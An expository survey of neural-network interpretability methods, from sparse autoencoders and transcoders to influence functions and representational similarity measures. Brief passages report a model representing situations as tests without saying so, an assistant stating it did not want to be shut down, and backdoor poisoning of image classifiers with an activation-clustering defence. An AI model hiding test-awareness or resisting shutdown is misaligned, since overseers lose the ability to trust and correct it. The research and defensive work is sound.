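| red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1 | √2λ ≈ 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which favours the combined features. If the next layer outputs the red value, which is 1 for both red objects, the separate features suit it better. If the next layer instead outputs ReLU(red + square − 1), which is 1 only for the red square, the combined feature suits it better. The autoencoder learns the combined features in both cases.

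Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, a dictionary of pairs would need nine active features, while a dictionary of single properties would need only six. The Apollo researchers made this point themselves in the discussion of the post, and added that the network still might not use the sparser dictionary.

The last example is a network with ten hidden neurons that learns to approximate x². Its output is a weighted sum of the ten neurons, so only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output. A version with three neurons shows the problem:

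x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

This is exact at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At x = 3 the neurons have values (3, 2, 1), and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Changing them to (5, 1, 1) still gives 9, because the change is at right angles to the output weights, (1, 2, 2). The direction that affects the output is (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. PCA on the activations for the four inputs gives (0.78, 0.57, 0.26) as the main direction, about 36 degrees away from it.

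In this example, anyone could find the right direction by reading the output weights. The post therefore describes a larger case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and each function uses ten neurons. Each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average, so the functions' subspaces overlap. A decomposition could return many directions that seem related to one of the functions but don't match the directions that later layers use.

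### What readers replied

Several readers replied that researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output, as Templeton and colleagues did with features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Apollo researchers answered that such a test gives some evidence of an effect but can't distinguish the right direction from one close to it. In the three-neuron network, for example, moving the activation one unit along the correct direction changes the output by 3, and moving it along the PCA direction changes the output by 2.44, so the PCA direction would pass most tests even though it is wrong.

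The result of an intervention also depends on the prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a language model that both respond to the word "green" and have similar top examples. Both were active when researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. The answer changed from "green" to "red" when they suppressed one feature, but not when they suppressed the other. This second feature connected mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

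Anthropic then tested whether these later connections help predict a feature's effects. For each of ten groups of similar-looking features, a language model ranked the features by how likely each was to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 from top examples alone and 0.381 with the connections added. The improvement is modest and the test was small, but the result supports the post's fourth premise, that a feature's examples leave out information about its role that the later layers supply.

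Another reader argued that a readable translation is useful even if the network divides things differently, because people learn a good deal from knowing that the activations represent "red" and "square", whether or not the network combines them. The Apollo researchers objected that the same argument would defend using individual neurons, which describe the activations without error. They argued that if researchers must study later layers to turn either description into the network's own features, then studying those layers is the main task. The reader replied that people can learn which concepts are present from a good translation but not from neurons.

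This disagreement is partly about the purpose of an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded faithfulness, the descriptions helped auditors at Anthropic discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test when its output didn't mention this, a finding they corroborated by other methods. This supports the translation view when the goal is to learn what information a network holds, but it doesn't establish which computation used the information.

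Some readers also doubted that toy examples reveal much about large networks, and one suspected, based on existing results, that artefacts like those in the x² example are not a major problem for sparse autoencoders in practice. The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

Another reader pointed out that weights are not enough either, because someone who knows every weight in a classifier but not what its inputs stand for can't tell whether it is safe to use.

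### Grouping inputs by their gradients

One way to group inputs by the computation they trigger is to compare how training on each input would change the weights. For a given input, the gradient of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) measures how a small change to each weight would affect that error. Weights that did not contribute to the output have a gradient of 0.

A network can compute the absolute value of x with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The inputs 0.1 and −0.1 are close together and give the same output, but they use different neurons. If the output is slightly too low for each input, the gradients for 0.1 and −0.1 have a cosine similarity of 0, while those for 0.1 and 3 have a similarity of 1. Grouping by gradient therefore puts 0.1 with 3, because both use the first neuron.

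Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied this idea to language. They proposed that a language model learns a large set of separate skills, which they called quanta, and looked for them as follows:

1. Choose tokens that the model predicts well. They used 10,000 tokens to which a small model from the Pythia family gave a probability above about 90%.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to all the weights, and scale it to length 1.
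3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Divide the tokens into groups, here 400, with spectral clustering, the eigenvalue method that SpRAy uses for heatmaps.

One cluster corresponded to continuing a numbered sequence. The next token was a different number in different texts, so a shared output can't explain the grouping. A model can use the same skill to predict "4" after "3" in a list of legal clauses and "8" after "7" in a list of recipe steps. The two lists may have hardly any words in common, so comparing their words would miss this similarity.

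Most clusters involved predicting the same token, but Michaud and colleagues usually found a coherent reason for the grouping beyond the token itself. The method also assigns each token to one skill. They considered this unrealistic because predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, suggesting that several skills contribute. A cluster gives examples of a skill but doesn't show how the network carries it out. They described the method as neither very principled nor scalable, and it required too much computation for large models.

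### Susceptibility clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use a related measure called susceptibility. It estimates how a part of the network would respond if a particular token, in a particular context, became slightly more common in the data. For a component C, such as an attention head, it is

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here ℓ(w) is the loss on that token when the network has weights w, L(w) is the average loss on all text, and φ(w) is a measurement tied to component C. The covariance is over many slightly altered versions of the trained weights. If φ is 1, 2 and 3 in three versions, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the covariance is about −0.067 and the susceptibility 0.067. If this difference doesn't vary with φ, the susceptibility is 0. Calculating the susceptibility for every attention head gives each token a list of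 numbers, which is used in place of an activation.

This measure is appealing because, at least in theory, it separates the data from the network. Gordon and colleagues showed that the list is a sum over patterns in the text. Each term multiplies how strongly a pattern accounts for the token by how strongly the network responds to that pattern. The first factor depends only on the data. If the network has not learned a pattern, its response is near 0, so the pattern can't distinguish one token from another. The unused parabola would drop out in the same way. Nobody can calculate the patterns directly, because that would require the full distribution of text, so the researchers infer them from clusters.

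They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for clusters with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a cluster's links that lead outside it, and found 510. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

The clusters often cut across surface similarity:

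| Tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| "(" in f(x) and "(" before an option in a list | separate clusters |
| "*" for multiplication and "*" for formatting text | separate clusters |
| "will", "must", "should", "would" after a subject | one cluster |
| "h", "u", "y", "o", "w" as variables after a multiplication sign | one cluster |

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters' tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a match. This suggests that many features found in activations correspond to patterns that the weights respond to, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the Apollo argument.

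The comparison has several limits, though. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several features, so a cluster may lack a match only because it reflects a different pattern in the same token. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the autoencoder's features lacked a cluster, and those features are the most likely to describe the data alone.

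The 510 groups remained more tightly linked than random groups in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searching those models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger networks. All the models belonged to one family.

Clusters can also help with methods that trace effects on later layers. One such tool reads concepts from a layer by averaging Jacobians, which are tables of how later values change with each activation value. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in an October edition of *Circuits Updates*, improved it by clustering the layer's activations and fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster. When they combined the results, the main benefit came from discarding clusters that gave poor readings.

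### Transcoders

A transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a small number of active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. The advantage of transcoders is that researchers can trace connections between features through the transcoder's weights.

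The change does not remove the problems in the Apollo post. If a layer only rotates the parabola, a transcoder can still learn a feature for each stretch of it, as one reader observed and the Apollo researchers accepted. The change also introduces a new risk. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. They learned the correct solution, which has two features per number. When he made the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) appear 5% of the time, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole list, which the original layer does not have. Training favoured memorising the list because this took one active feature instead of three, much as "red square" takes one instead of two.

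Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, although some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate. He expects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real networks, where neurons serve more than one feature.

Results on real models are mixed as of 2026. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to several later layers. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the original layers' outputs entirely with the transcoder's reconstructions, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of prompts. Researchers can restore an exact match for a single prompt by adding corrections and holding other parts of the computation fixed, but the resulting explanation primarily describes the substitute model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points to interventions on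 the original model as a partly independent check. In one case, replacing a feature for Texas with one for California led the original model to answer "Sacramento".

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders. In later layers, around half of all feature activations came from features that closely copied a single neuron. These features recurred across training runs more consistently than the others, and they accounted for most of the agreement with the original layer's Jacobian.

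They also built a substitute from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. It reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the layer's output less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour, which is close to what the Apollo post predicted. Transcoders did better at representing specific two-word phrases. In tests on 1,500 phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did.

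Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers should study neurons directly, without a second model.

### Decomposing the weights

Weight decomposition divides a network's weights into parts and identifies which parts each input needs. The animal network's weights, (0.1, 0, 10), split into a background part, (0.1, 0, 0), and an animal part, (0, 0, 10). Removing the background part changes no labels, while removing the animal part changes the label of both cows to "horse" and leaves the horses' labels unchanged. The background network has only one part, (1, 0, 0), and removing it changes the labels of the two grass pictures. Grouping the pictures by the parts they need therefore gives the same groups as clustering their concept contributions.

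Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. A second network estimates which pieces are needed for each token. Training keeps the number of needed pieces small while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed. Some combinations are random, and an algorithm chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

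This strict requirement prevents a decomposition from using a separate piece for every input, which would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the network. It also discourages the feature splitting that affects larger dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

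Bushnaq and colleagues mainly tested their decomposition on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It had about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them to process each token. Some pieces worked across several attention heads, including a pair that directed attention to recent tokens. But when they removed unneeded pieces at random or all together, the model performed only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output. They don't know how well a faithful decomposition must withstand such searches.

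The method has so far done poorly on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, which pairs each piece of the weights with a feature of the activations. A language model was given four texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

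| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Decomposing one matrix at a time may put the method of Bushnaq and colleagues at a disadvantage, since they had decomposed nearly all of their model together. But Cao and colleagues also have a more general reason for using activations. A weight matrix can be split into simple pieces in many ways, and the weights alone don't show which pieces matter for the inputs the network receives. Their method also made edits more precise. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

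Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a turn towards practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

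## Does likeness between inputs predict how a network treats them?

Similarity between inputs does not always predict how a network treats them. If it did, sorting the inputs would explain much of what a network does. In the four toy pictures, the animal network groups the two cows together although their raw forms are far apart. How often this happens in real networks is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "similar" means.

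### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar conveys very little until someone adds in what respect. One of his examples was luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their owners and destinations. These interests lead to different groupings, none of which is the correct one. Once someone names the respect, for example by saying that both bags weigh 20 kilograms, calling them similar adds nothing.

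The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in the 1960s that counting shared properties can't tell us how similar two things are if every possible property counts equally. By that count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, which is why his result is known as the ugly duckling theorem.

To see why, treat a property as the set of things that have it. Four pictures form 2⁴ = 16 sets. A property that two particular pictures share has to include both of them, and it can include or leave out each of the other two, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. Every pair therefore shares exactly four properties:

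| Pair | Shared properties |
|---|---|
| cow on grass, horse on grass | on grass; on grass or a cow; on grass or a horse; any picture |
| cow on grass, cow on beach | a cow; a cow or on grass; a cow or on a beach; any picture |
| cow on grass, horse on beach | a cow on grass or a horse on a beach; on grass or a horse; on a beach or a cow; any picture |

With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

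Counting only simple properties, such as "on grass" and "a cow", doesn't rule out "a cow on grass or a horse on a beach", because which properties are simple depends on the starting vocabulary. We can call a picture "matched" if it shows a cow on grass or a horse on a beach. If "a cow" and "matched" are the basic properties, the two grass pictures differ in both, while the cow on grass and the horse on the beach are both matched. "On grass" becomes the complicated property, since it means "a matched cow or an unmatched horse".

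Logic gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, so how much each property counts has to be settled some other way. In a trained network, the learned weights settle it. Distance in raw pixels also gives each property a weight, but one that doesn't depend on the network. Likeness between inputs, measured this way, predicts how a network treats them only to the extent that the two weightings agree.

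### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a rule, known as a backdoor, in a network by tampering with its training data. For example, the attacker sticks a small patch on some pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The network then recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes any stop sign with the patch for a speed limit. The patch works much like the source tag in the horse photographs, except that someone put it there on purpose. The training pictures labelled "speed limit" contain two groups, real speed limit signs and patched stop signs, that lead to the same output for different reasons.

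Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested whether k-means could separate such groups. They poisoned some pictures of handwritten digits by inverting a few pixels in the corner and labelling each picture as the next digit, so a marked 6 was labelled "7". After training a small network on the dataset containing these pictures, they split all the pictures with one label into two clusters, once by raw pixels and once by activations in the last hidden layer. The F1 score in the table falls when a method misses poisoned pictures or flags clean ones.

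| Share of pictures poisoned | Raw pixels: accuracy | Raw pixels: F1 | Activations: accuracy and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% | nearly 100% |
| 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% | nearly 100% |

Clustering the raw pictures was less accurate than calling every picture clean, which would have been right about 90% of the time because 10% were poisoned. The marked 6s among the 7s look different from the rest, but handwriting also varies in slant and thickness, and k-means probably split the pictures by one of these larger differences.

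Chen and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because the network still has to distinguish ordinary 6s from ordinary 7s. A marked 6 therefore produces activations close to those of other 6s, even though its final label is "7". In an experiment that supports this, they merged 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters separated the poisoned pictures from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, rather than separating the 7s from the 9s, which the network had never needed to learn to distinguish.

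K-means finds two clusters in clean data too, so finding them doesn't show that the data was poisoned. The most reliable check that Chen and colleagues found was to train a new network without a suspicious cluster and see how it labels the pictures left out. It mostly gives clean pictures the label they came with and poisoned pictures their original digit. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering activations separates clean from poisoned pictures poorly when the planted mark is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

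### Which training texts shape an answer

With language models, researchers can ask which training texts are responsible for an answer, and whether those texts resemble it. The direct test is to remove a text, train the model again and compare the answers, but doing this for every text is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients instead. If z is a training text and q is a query, meaning a prompt together with the model's answer, the influence of z on q is

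I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Without H, the formula would compare gradients much as the search for skills in Pythia models did. With H, a weight counts for less if the rest of the training data already strongly constrains it.

Suppose a model has two weights, the query's gradient is (2, 1), and two texts have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 3). Without H, the texts' scores are 4 and 3. Now suppose H = diag(4, 1), meaning the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The scores become 1 and 3, so the order reverses.

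*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied a fast approximation of this formula to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with it. One was a news report about a governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the query but had similar themes. They included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

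The kind of likeness between a query and its most influential texts also depended on the layer. For a query about measuring inflation, Grosse and colleagues calculated influence separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the largest model. The most influential texts for the lower and upper thirds repeated the phrase "Consumer Price Index" from the answer. The most influential text for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators without using the phrase.

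Larger models still responded to exact wording. When the query was a famous quotation, the 100 most influential texts all contained nearly the same passage, at every model size. Word order also mattered. Texts that mentioned the first president of the United States and then George Washington influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the United States was". Texts that stated the same fact in the same words, but with the key phrases in the opposite order, had almost no influence. So neither shared words nor shared meaning is enough to predict influence.

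This evidence comes mostly from reading the top texts for selected queries, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) supports part of it. That paper used a different estimator on a small model and also found that the most influential texts shared many words with the answer. However, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to the training data affect small and large models in correlated ways. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites both results when discussing whether its own small-model findings would hold at larger scale. The two results are compatible, since a dataset could help or harm both models to a similar degree even if different texts in it matter most to each.

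Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They ranked 100,000 training texts for each of 100 queries, once by influence and once by BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the two rankings shared 11% of their top 100 texts, over 100 times what two unrelated rankings would share. For some queries the rankings agreed almost completely, and for others not at all. Better estimates of influence agreed more with BM25. When Anders and colleagues left the Hessian out of the influence estimate, the overlap was only 1%. So the disagreement is partly due to poor estimates of influence, and the true overlap could be higher than 11%.

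Word matching is often better than influence methods at finding texts that state a particular fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found this with an 8-billion-parameter model. It also found that as models improved, more of the most influential texts stated the fact. Such tests favour word matching, because a text that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed this advantage by consistently changing the answers in the training data, and influence methods then did better than both BM25 (a word-matching method) and comparisons of embeddings.

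These studies don't establish whether the top texts have the property the model needed to learn. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences their filters identified as having a certain property. They then tested both models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and kept the pairs that only the first model judged correctly. Finally, they looked for the training texts that influenced the correct sentence much more than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table gives the best result among three influence methods, for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

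| Property | Top ten texts with the property | Comparison with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "there are" with words such as "few" or "all" | up to 86% | influence better |
| word order in "which" questions | up to 51% | about equal |
| words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% | influence better |
| "himself" and "herself" | up to 30% | BM25 better, with 100% |

BM25 was perfect on the last property because the two test sentences differ in a single word, so matching training sentences that contained "himself" was enough. But the influential texts without the property were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can also help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself", and BM25's score would not reflect that.

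For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, about 19% of the top ten texts mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing sentences with both names, from which models are commonly assumed to learn such facts, lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so the models seem to have relied partly on other evidence. However, some of the result is an artefact, because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gave extra weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

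### Comparing two networks

Researchers also want to know whether two networks, or a network and a brain, represent inputs in the same way. Comparing activations directly makes little sense, since the tenth neuron in one network has no particular connection to the tenth neuron in another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead:

1. Run the same inputs through both systems and record the activations.
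2. In each system, calculate the distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. A score of 1 means that the distances rise and fall together.

For the four toy pictures, the distances in the animal network and those in the background network have a correlation of −0.50, which correctly indicates that the two networks arrange the pictures differently.

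Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses likeness instead of distance. It subtracts each neuron's average activation, then multiplies the activations of every two inputs entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives a table K with one row and one column per input. The score for two networks is

CKA = Σ K₁K₂ / √(Σ K₁² × Σ K₂²)

where each sum runs over all entries of the tables. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the animal and background networks it is 0.006.

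Both scores depend heavily on the inputs. As explained in the first section, we can't tell the two networks apart with a probe dataset that contains only the cow on grass and the horse on the beach. If the dataset has two copies of each picture, then in each network the distance between copies is 0 and all other distances are equal, so RSA and CKA both give a perfect score of 1.

In *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced the same effect in full-sized image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and others on photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained with the pixel classified perfectly when it was present and did no better than chance without it, so they had learned to classify by the pixel alone.

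In one version, the distances between the pixel positions mirrored the ordinary network's distances between classes. For instance, if the ordinary network placed cats near dogs, the cat pixel was close to the dog pixel. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was then about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower with other pixel positions, or when the test pictures had no pixel.

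The researchers had chosen those positions to make the measure misleading, so they also tried a more natural arrangement. They put the pixels for animate things in one area and those for inanimate things in another, with subdivisions for categories such as faces and bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did. Many features of real photographs follow the same hierarchy. For example, cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in colour, texture and shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that a high RSA score can't confirm a model of the brain, although a low one can rule it out.

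Some philosophers hold that a representation's content consists entirely of its relations to other representations. On that view, a high score means that two systems represent the pictures alike. But the view also implies that a detector of single pixels can represent animals the same way an ordinary network does.

### Subtracting the likeness of the inputs

Two networks can get a high similarity score without having learned anything. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. The first layers of these networks had a CKA similarity score of 0.99 when compared on 20 photographs. A trained network and a version of it trained further on the same kind of photographs scored only 0.95. The random networks seemed more alike because early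 layers tend to keep similar pictures close together, whatever their weights.

Cui and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the likeness already present in the inputs. They calculate a table K⁰ from the raw pictures in the same way as K from the activations, then find the multiple of K⁰ that fits K best and remove it:

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ KK⁰ / Σ (K⁰)²

Suppose three pairs of inputs have likeness (1, 2, 2) in raw form, (5, 5, 6) in one network and (1, 7, 6) in another. Without centring, the two networks' similarity score is 76/86 ≈ 0.88. For both networks, the best-fitting multiple of the raw likenesses is α = 3. Subtracting (3, 6, 6) from each network's values leaves (2, −1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0), which are exact opposites, so the score was high only because both networks had preserved the likeness of the raw inputs.

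For the real networks, the correction reduced the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. Cui and colleagues then tested whether the scores could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones at eight depths. At the fourth depth, ordinary CKA identified 0% or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth depth on, neither version identified more than a few.

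The correction helps less in deeper layers, possibly because the likeness of the inputs no longer affects the activations in a simple additive way. The deeper layers may also really have differed, since the trained networks had learned different classes. In another test, the corrected score was hardly better at predicting which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted pictures, with the correlation rising from 0.139 to 0.145.

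### Easy features hide hard ones

Even without this confound, distances between activations can misrepresent what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1. Changing any one of those four entries reverses the answer to the hard question, so surface similarity is a very poor guide to that answer: two lists can match in 31 of their 32 entries and still have opposite answers.

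The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists. But in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature for only about 5%. A plot of the two main directions showed two clusters that matched the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

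The hard feature mattered to the network's answers despite its small share of the variance. Moving the activations along its direction reversed the answers to the hard question and left the answers to the easy one unchanged. This reversal took a smaller shift than the equivalent reversal for the easy feature.

A simple case shows how this distorts RSA. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The output uses only the sign of each neuron, so it gets both features right. But two inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, while two that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart. Across the four possible combinations of features, this network has an RSA score of 1.00 with a network that computes only the easy feature, and −0.44 with one that computes only the hard feature.

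Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained networks. Two networks that had learned the same hard features could even appear less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. They trace this to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, so two networks can reach the same answers with different activations. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

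The bias doesn't always favour easy features. ResNets, a common type of image classifier, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour faster. Some combinations of training methods also produced a slight bias towards hard features. Lampinen and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may inherit the bias, because training rewards them for reconstructing whatever varies most, but they did not test this.

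Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason to worry less. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble each other by almost any measure. They prove a version of this. If the activations of two networks match up to a linear transformation and a shift in two successive layers, some individual neurons must match too. The guaranteed share of matching neurons is at least

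m / d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number whose nonlinear steps the task requires. If a task needs 900 of 1,000 neurons, at least 90% match, but if it needs only 10, the theorem guarantees only 1%. It therefore says most about networks with little spare capacity, and the networks in these experiments may have had a good deal. The two results don't contradict each other, since a hard feature can be one small part of an otherwise easy task.

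### Inputs that only one network treats as alike

A single score can't show where two networks differ. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for groups of inputs that network A treats as alike and network B does not. Their method, RDX, has four steps:

1. For each input i, rank all the others by their distance from it in network A, and do the same in network B. Using ranks makes the two networks comparable even if one has much larger activations.
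2. For each pair of inputs, compare the ranks Rᴬ and Rᴮ with the formula G = tanh(γ(Rᴬ − Rᴮ) / min(Rᴬ, Rᴮ)). The result lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if the inputs are closer in A. The constant γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits.
3. Turn each G into a link that is strongest where G is most negative, and divide the linked inputs into clusters with spectral clustering.
4. Discard the cluster with the weakest links, where the networks mostly agree, and show people a small set of pictures from each of the others.

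Dividing by the smaller rank makes close neighbours count most. With γ = 1, if one picture is another's nearest neighbour in A but its 101st nearest in B, G is almost exactly −1. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the difference is still 100, but G is only −0.20. In the toy example, RDX would link the two cows when A is the animal network, and the two grass pictures when A is the background network.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on two versions of a small network trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. The version saved early in training was 94% accurate and the final one 98%. Non-negative factorisation extracts concepts from each version separately and displays the pictures that contain the most of each concept. It produced nearly identical sets of pictures for both versions. Such pictures tend to be clear examples that both versions handle well. Sparse autoencoders and k-means also failed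 to explain the difference. RDX found groups of digits that the early version treated as alike and the final version had learned to separate.

Similarity that both networks inherit from the inputs largely cancels out in this comparison, so RDX addresses the same confound as the correction by Cui and colleagues. But the paper's main numerical test favours RDX, because it counts how often the displayed pairs are closer in one network than in the other, which is what RDX searches for. As with other activation-based methods, researchers would still need an intervention to find out whether a difference affects the output.

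### When surface similarity is a good guide

Surface similarity between inputs is most informative about a network's early layers, which largely preserve the arrangement of the inputs. This happens even in networks with random weights, so surface similarity in those layers is little evidence of what a particular network has learned.

Likeness between inputs is also useful when the task depends on form. Someone can search for the word "himself" to find where a model saw it, or for a passage they suspect it has memorised. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature depended on a single entry, and a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Biologists rely on a similar rule when they infer what a protein does from proteins with similar sequences, although the rule has exceptions.

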